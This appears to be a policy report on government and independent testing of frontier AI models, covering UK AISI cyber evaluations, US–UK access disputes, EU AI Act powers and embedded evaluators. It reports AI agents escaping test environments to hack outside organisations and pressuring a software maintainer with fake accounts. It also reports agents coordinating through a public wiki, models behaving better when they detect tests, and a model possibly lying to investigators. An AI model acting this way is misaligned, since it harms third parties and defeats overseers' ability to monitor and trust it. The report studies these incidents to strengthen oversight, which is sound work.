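In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each (a token is a word or part of a word).

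These tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

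With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

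The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial machinery.

AISI's report does not state how long AISI had access to the model. Anthropic's system card, the model's safety report, says outside testers received a snapshot before release. It does not name the tester that ran the network attacks, but the results match AISI's. Anthropic's staff began using the first version on 24 February, so outside testers had at most six weeks before the announcement, unless they received it before staff did.

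The test seems to have had little effect on the release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the system card attributes that decision to Anthropic's own testing, in which the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic says it included the outside results in its overall risk assessment. AISI's main contribution was public confirmation from an organization that was not selling the model. Readers had reason to want a second opinion, because a company that calls its product too dangerous for general release is also advertising it.

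That opinion quickly went out of date. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI noted that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release. An inspector who tests a model only once, before launch, would miss that improvement.

### When the test itself went wrong

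In July 2026 AISI discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people. The worst case involved Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

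AISI had given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the developer's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. AISI published a report on 4 August and has since tightened its test environments.

Some testers run a model without the safeguards that protect the public. After the incident, a developer could reasonably ask whether AISI's laboratory was secure enough for the next model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic, whose own tests had gone wrong in a similar way, paused some outside cyber evaluations that summer.

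### September 2026

At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". According to Ticong, the decision caused private concern in the government and at AISI.

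AISI could still use the public version, Fable 5.1, but only with its safeguards on. OpenAI was still cooperating, and AISI tested the company's new GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic left AISI out.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the White House did this with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

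*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three models that the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic seemed to have complied, at least for Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Both companies declined to comment.

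The American reason makes some sense for customers, who could use a model to hack an American network before anyone had fixed the network's flaws. It makes less sense for AISI, whose testers report the flaws they find to the developer. Officially, the White House was asking only to go first, which would have been harmless if testers had plenty of time, but developers give them only a few weeks. If a model is ready 30 days before launch and American agencies use 25 of those days, AISI gets five, and the developer has almost no time to fix the flaws AISI finds.

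The British government argued its case mostly in private. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the change restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes it more cautiously, as permission for developers to share models without getting into trouble with the administration. The developers still had no obligation to share anything.

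The reversal came 17 days after the request became public. The gap was longer for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, because AISI had already missed its release almost six weeks earlier.

OpenAI, at least, has since given AISI extensive access. On 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a better-defended network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. AISI said it expected to test other companies' models in future.

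### Does being useful secure access?

AISI's strategy has been to make itself so useful that developers want it to test their models. The record up to August 2026 suggests that this has worked fairly well. Companies that had been reluctant in 2024 were sharing unprotected models and internal documents a year later, though no British law required them to.

Being useful to developers could also make a tester too friendly with them, as Beim found with bank examiners who depended on bankers' goodwill. AISI has published accounts of misbehaviour by Anthropic's model and of its own part in the accident. This is some evidence that it has not become too friendly, though outsiders cannot see what it chose not to publish.

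The September request exposed a different weakness. AISI had made itself useful to Anthropic, but the White House was now deciding, and it lost little by keeping British testers waiting. After the Commerce Department's letter in June, Anthropic would have taken a large risk by defying the same administration to get a better test report. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in July that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to advanced AI.

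The July accident may also have influenced Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. Ticong asks why AISI could test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to American organisations, but not its successor. The White House request is the better explanation, because Anthropic mentioned coordination with the US government and Butcher reports that the request prompted the restriction.

Supporters of AISI's strategy could answer that AISI regained its access within weeks. The White House has not explained the reversal. American officials may have valued AISI's findings, or they may have wanted to end a quarrel with an ally whose prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met President Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. If they wanted to end the quarrel, AISI owes its access to diplomacy, and a government with equally good testers but worse relations with Washington might have stayed shut out.

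Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, turn Inspect into an industry standard, and research problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. AISI would then still have work to do if it lost access again, but the British government would not learn from that work what the next Mythos can do to a hospital's network.

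### Proposals for a British law

The government elected in 2024 originally planned a law on the most powerful models. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* says the law would have made the institute an arm's-length body, working at some distance from ministers. In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark still promised legislation in an answer to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When an MP asked that July about statutory powers for AISI, Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government repeated this in the House of Lords in January 2026, according to Westminster Brief.

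Regulating at the point of use means a medical regulator checks an AI tool for doctors and a financial regulator checks one for banks. This approach suits most products, but none of these regulators is responsible for testing before release whether a general-purpose model can hack into a power company.

| Proposal | What it would do for AISI's access | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The government's AI bill | Give the institute a separate legal footing, with rules aimed at the most powerful models | AISI still had no power to compel access in November 2026 |
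| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible precursors | A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, due in Parliament on 8 September 2026 |
| Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Nothing directly; operators of critical infrastructure would face tighter rules on reporting AI-related breaches | Narayan planned to announce them on 12 October 2026 |
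| Regulation if voluntary testing fails | Not specified | Narayan said in August 2026 that the government would consider it |

Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support. Sobel's bill would also do more about AI built in Britain than about models from California. The cyber amendments are the most likely of the four to pass, because the government supports them and already has a bill to attach them to. Under these amendments, officials would learn about attacks after they happened.

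Narayan told Reuters that he did not want to obsess over the mechanism as long as it protected the public. Seven weeks later it failed, for a reason unrelated to public safety in Britain. The failure was a fair test of his condition for considering regulation, but its quick reversal removed much of the pressure to act.

A law that gave AISI powers over companies could also make it more accountable by setting out its duties to MPs. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. He wrote that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

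### Could it bind an American company?

Parliament could require companies to let AISI test a frontier model before they offer it in Britain, and could make refusal punishable by a fine. Several leading developers have British offices, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British courts could fine them.

The difficulty comes if the US government forbids the access that Britain requires. A company could obey both governments by not selling the model in Britain, but then AISI would still have no access and British customers would have no model. If the company had to disobey one of them, it would probably disobey Britain, because the US Commerce Department can stop an American developer's sales to foreigners everywhere, while Britain could at most threaten to close one medium-sized market.

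A law would be more useful against informal pressure. The September request was not a legal order, as far as anyone has reported. If the White House asks a company to stop sharing a model, a legal duty to share it would give the company a good excuse to refuse, which it lacks when sharing is voluntary. The White House would then have to drop the request or issue a formal order, which it might have to defend in court.

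Compulsion might also reduce what AISI sees. A developer that resents the law could hand over only a finished model with its safeguards on, whereas under the voluntary arrangement AISI has received versions without safeguards, classifier scores and daily contact with engineers. Parliament could require some of this by statute, but it would be hard to draft a clause that makes engineers helpful.

Even a well-drafted duty would work only if developers were willing to use it against their own government. In June, Anthropic obeyed the Commerce letter without waiting for a court.

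## The European Union: strong legal powers over companies based elsewhere

The European Union already has the kind of law that Britain has only discussed. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, the AI Act of 2024 covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from OpenAI or Anthropic, test their models and have a model taken off the market. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and has so far mostly asked questions.

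Every developer covered by the act must document its models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and AI acting outside human control.

### What the AI Office can demand

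Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. JPMorgan's examiners could also ask for any information they wanted, but they still depended on figures the bank had arranged.

The AI Office can avoid that problem by testing the model itself. *Article 92* allows it to do so to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk to the whole EU, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states meet. The Commission can then request access to the model through its programming interface or other means, including its source code.

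Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission can require risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a restriction or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this makes the harsher measures easier to order, though a court would probably expect good evidence for them.

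The largest fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for failing to give access to a model without showing that the model is dangerous.

The act does not specify how much access testers may get. The Commission settled this in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Testers may get the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change its internal state as it runs, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. This full white-box access is more than either CAISI or AISI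 is publicly known to have received.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logs that would show what the testers are doing. Otherwise, the developer could read the testers' questions, learn what they suspect, and prepare the model for the next round of tests.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer, or with any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This should reduce conflicts of interest, but it could leave few candidates if the Commission is strict, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them.

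### From a question to an order

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient.

The Commission's first formal step is usually to request information from the developer. If the answers are inadequate, it can adopt a decision demanding access to the model. The decision must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. Before requiring any changes, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

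A fine requires separate proceedings, in which the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

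The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure, even before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. This is the nearest European equivalent to the American export-control letter of June. But the four articles of the act do not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue in court that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power through an implementing regulation.

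### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, gives developers a say in who tests their models. Most of the relevant developers have signed it. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to have independent outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test for systemic risks.

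The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluators if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no one qualified. The second exception is easy to abuse because the developer does the searching. The developer also chooses the evaluators. Wells Fargo hired its own reviewers too, but the San Francisco Fed had to approve them.

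Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment in the Code as an offence, although the Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets a fine. Developers may also comply with the act by means other than the Code. In November several civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations itself, including the results of evaluations.

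### The dispute over Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the AI Office could not yet compel anyone to show it a model. The Commission spent weeks asking for access without success. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that Commission officials had met the company four or five times by 11 May. European banks were especially worried because they run a lot of old software and large American banks already had the model.

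OpenAI took the opportunity to look more helpful. That same week it offered its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with security briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to ensure Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended". LaCasse notes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that competitors were presenting themselves as alternatives while access to other models remained uncertain.

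Anthropic had reasons to hesitate. The White House opposed giving Mythos to more organisations, and the company was already in a dispute with the US government. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might also want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He said AISI had a proven record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". If he was right, a new inspectorate will struggle to get access because it can't build a reputation without inspecting anything.

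European politicians tried to embarrass Anthropic. A committee of the European Parliament invited the company to a hearing on 6 May, but it declined because of the short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission to call for access. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, warned that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

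Anthropic gave way before August, at least in principle. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company had offered to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing. Eleven days later the American export-control letter stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners. According to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had not yet led to access.

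On 10 September the Commission said that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was more than three months after the offer, and the American ban accounts for only eighteen days of that time. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether political pressure produced the agreement with Anthropic. The new powers may have helped turn the offer into access, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

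Opinions differ on how much the delay mattered. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament's committee that companies were already finding and fixing flaws with less sophisticated models. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, worried that giving only some organisations access to more advanced models created a bottleneck and weakened Europe's control over its own technology. Both could be right, because a bank can fix many flaws with an ordinary model and still be exposed to those that only the best model finds.

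### Defending a network and checking a company

ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos through a voluntary programme, not through an inspection. The Next Web presents this access as one of the first examples of the AI Act's system in operation, but the Commission has not announced any demand for access under Article 92.

An agency that wants to defend European networks needs a model that can find their weaknesses, and needs it before attackers have anything similar. It has little reason to check whether Anthropic follows its own safety procedures, but the AI Office has to. For this, the AI Office needs the company's risk assessments and incident records, and ideally versions of the model with and without safeguards. ENISA could not find out just by using Mythos whether Anthropic had reported every incident.

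The two kinds of access overlap when a defender finds that a model is more capable than its developer reported. ENISA also advises the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so it could pass on such a finding. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version of the model ENISA has, and the usefulness of the finding would depend on that.

OpenAI's offer in May was also mainly about defence. A developer risks little by giving this kind of access generously, because the recipients use it to look for faults in their own systems.

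### The first formal requests

The AI Office began enforcement with a small staff. It has far fewer testers than AISI, which has no legal powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. In June, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

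The office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risks got extra questions. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, says that more than 30 companies received requests and that most were not already in informal talks with the office. This was a sensible way to reach companies that had kept quiet, but it also let a developer on friendly terms with the office avoid a formal request for a while.

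OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins that summer, at Hugging Face and three other organisations, before they told the public, as Reuters reported on 31 July (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

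Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in October without naming the companies. The questions covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In a further request in November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

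The AI Office still relies heavily on developers to report their own failures. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission acknowledged receiving an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was late. Members of the Scientific Panel have warned that many incidents may go unreported. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which could help because an employee may know about an escape that the company has not disclosed.

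On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Does the act cover a model that is still being tested?

The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The break-ins happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped.

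An anonymous Commission official quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) agreed that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but said it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good reason for somebody to have this power, but it does not show that the AI Act grants it. An agent that breaks into a server has not been offered to anyone in Europe, and the exemption, as worded, also covers accidents.

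The Commission's better argument is that the exemption covers models only before they reach the market, so it should not protect a new test of a model already on sale. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was on sale in Europe when it escaped, OpenAI would struggle to call it a prototype. Some duties also begin before release, which suggests that the act covers at least some development. For example, a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

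This dispute matters most for models that a company uses internally and may never sell in Europe. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations. On Scannell's reading, the AI Office probably could not examine such a model, however dangerous it was. The official's reading would allow an examination only after the model had escaped and done some damage in Europe.

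### What a fine would cost OpenAI

OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 was roughly $20 billion, so the largest fine the Commission could impose in 2026, at 3% of turnover, is roughly $600 million. The true limit is probably lower, because an annualised figure extrapolates from a short period, and a fast-growing company takes in less than that over the full year. A fine in 2027 would be based on turnover in 2026. For any large company, the maximum equals about eleven days' revenue.

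Leaving the EU market would probably cost OpenAI much more than the maximum fine. Suppose that a fifth of its revenue comes from the EU and that half of this remains after the cost of serving customers there (both proportions are invented). OpenAI would then lose $2 billion a year by leaving, more than three times the maximum fine. At the same margin, a year's absence would cost less than the fine only if the EU provided less than 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

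A developer therefore has little reason to leave Europe just to avoid a fine, but it might choose to pay one. If OpenAI thought that showing its weights to outsiders would cost it more than $600 million, it would do better to refuse access and pay. The Commission could presumably make a new request and fine it again, but each fine takes months to impose. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but it authorises only fines, so it is unclear whether the Commission can charge a developer for each week of refusal.

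An order restricting sales would put more pressure on a developer, because its cost would grow over time, as the cost of Wells Fargo's asset cap did. In the deterrence condition, it would raise the penalty from $600 million to $2 billion for every year it lasted. European companies that had built products on the model would bear part of that cost. The US government, which increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, might also retaliate.

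### The powers nobody has tried

By 6 December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93, an interim measure or a fine. The civil society groups that wrote in November want it to move on to every formal step, from evaluations to market removal and fines. Regnier had said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", but it had not yet tested a model under its own powers.

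Going slowly could keep the Commission from losing its first court case, which might happen if it took on two large companies with a weak argument about testing. A defeat could narrow its powers for years. A better first case might involve a model that is clearly on sale in Europe and a developer that has plainly failed to answer a question. But the evaluation unit will not find out whether 36 people can examine a frontier model until it tries, and AISI had years of practice before it tested Mythos.

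A demand for a model's weights would be the hardest test of the law. Sending an American developer's weights to Brussels would probably count as an export under American law, so the Commerce Department could require a licence and refuse to grant it. The Commission could send its testers to San Francisco instead, but the American rule on "deemed exports" also applies to foreigners given access inside the United States.

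## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

The European Union can order a developer to open a frontier model to testers, but it has not yet done so. METR has no legal powers, yet in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They are there for an embedded assessment, in which outsiders evaluate a developer from inside with access similar to an employee's.

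### What outside testing misses

Most outside evaluators test a model through an interface shortly before its release. They can learn, for example, whether the model could help someone attack a network, but they learn very little about what the company allows the copies it uses internally to do, which of those copies it monitors, or how its staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm.

Developers use their most capable models internally, as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, before outsiders get access. Charnock and colleagues point out that these agents may have fewer safeguards than the public version and may be able to reach model weights or training systems. A test tied to a model's release won't happen if the company never releases it.

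The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began with internal use of this kind, a hacking test that should have kept OpenAI's agents isolated. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but learned only the following week that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI had not known that its agents were hacking the company, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. (Apollo tests models for deception and wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the argument.)

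A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Charnock and colleagues report that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent during one part of its training. They add that signs of scheming can appear partway through training and then disappear from view, so a tester who gets only the finished model may miss them.

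An embedded evaluator can test the company's real monitoring system, question the people who run it, and compare their answers with the company's documents. A copy of the system made for outsiders would soon be out of date, because developers keep changing their agents' tools and permissions. Working on the premises can also be safer for the company, because the evaluator can use a company laptop that stays in the building, whereas deep remote access means sending credentials over the internet to an outside network.

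Working on site does not guarantee that evaluators will find problems, as the case of the OCC's 65 staff at JPMorgan showed. Employees may hold back in front of evaluators or move awkward discussions to channels they cannot read.

### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out an embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. In July and August it carried out another at OpenAI with Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The evaluators found problems at both companies.

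| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One METR employee | Two from METR, one from Redwood |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
| Subject | Part of the system that monitors internal agents | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident |
| Limits | One-off visit, with a follow-up only tentatively planned | No use of the main model, no direct access to data systems |
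| Publication | METR needed no approval for the risk report that included its results | OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information |

In May, METR included its results from Anthropic in a report on four developers. The published text leaves out some supporting context and does not mark every omission, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

The terms of the six-day investigation at OpenAI are better documented. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions. OpenAI chose the period the questions would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and added one of them, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation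 and planned repairs, and how training had produced agents that behaved like this.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, records of what an agent did and how it reasoned, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts, they pointed out what was missing, and in response OpenAI chose to invite them back twice and fill the gaps. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

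According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had asked that outside experts in such investigations be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. But at OpenAI the investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

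The evaluators also had far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Any inspector with a few days and a million records will probably need AI to read them, and the best model available may come from the company under inspection.

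Members of Congress received less information than the investigators did. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained on 2 September that OpenAI had failed to release the logs he had asked for. A week later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted any information during the METR and Redwood review.

### Seven choices for the next assessment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, set out seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make.

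| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can reach, model alignment | All three as a minimum |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees and reasons for any refusal |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer likes, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
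| Terms | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Settle all four before work begins |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | None, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, a government | The senior employee first, then the board |

They prefer continuous assessment mainly because internal systems change quickly. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but both sides have to guess its length before the evaluators understand what they are examining. The OpenAI investigation took three times as long as planned. A company that decides when to invite evaluators can also wait until it expects a good result.

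Unannounced visits would prevent that, and the IAEA uses them, but they are hard to arrange at an AI company because evaluators need vetting, equipment and supervised access to sensitive systems. Continuous assessment offers much of the same advantage because evaluators are always present and may open any log on any day. The company therefore cannot know how many inspections are left, knowledge that helps the violator in Dresher's inspection game.

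### Three ways to measure access

Charnock and colleagues define access by comparison with an employee who does similar work. Two papers from January 2026 use other scales.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sets out three levels of access, meant to fit the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. The middle level is grey-box access with substantial information, and the highest is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a model far more capable than its predecessor. The paper treats time as a separate part of access, with options from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo and Britain's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

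*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The lowest level describes the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible.

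The same review can score very differently on these scales. In August the investigators at OpenAI had unusually rich information, including the agents' unedited reasoning, but could not query the main model. On the three-level scale, they rank near the top for information and below the lowest level for access to that model. They met the employee standard because they had about as much access to the model as OpenAI's researchers, who could not use it either, but they still lacked access they needed for the investigation. An evaluator could also have a model's full weights and know nothing about who supervises it.

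"Employee-like" access is a useful standard because a company can't easily argue that it is unsafe for outsiders to see what hundreds of its staff see every day. But employees' access varies widely, so Charnock and colleagues use as their benchmark the access of staff who assess risks or, where appropriate, of senior alignment researchers.

### The chief executives' promises

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them continuing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, a much weaker commitment.

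Anthropic has publicly gone further than other AI companies in bringing in independent evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about 13 times CAISI's budget.

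METR's team followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. It also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

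Nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the Accenture deal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may have little value if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on company decisions.

### How independent are the evaluators?

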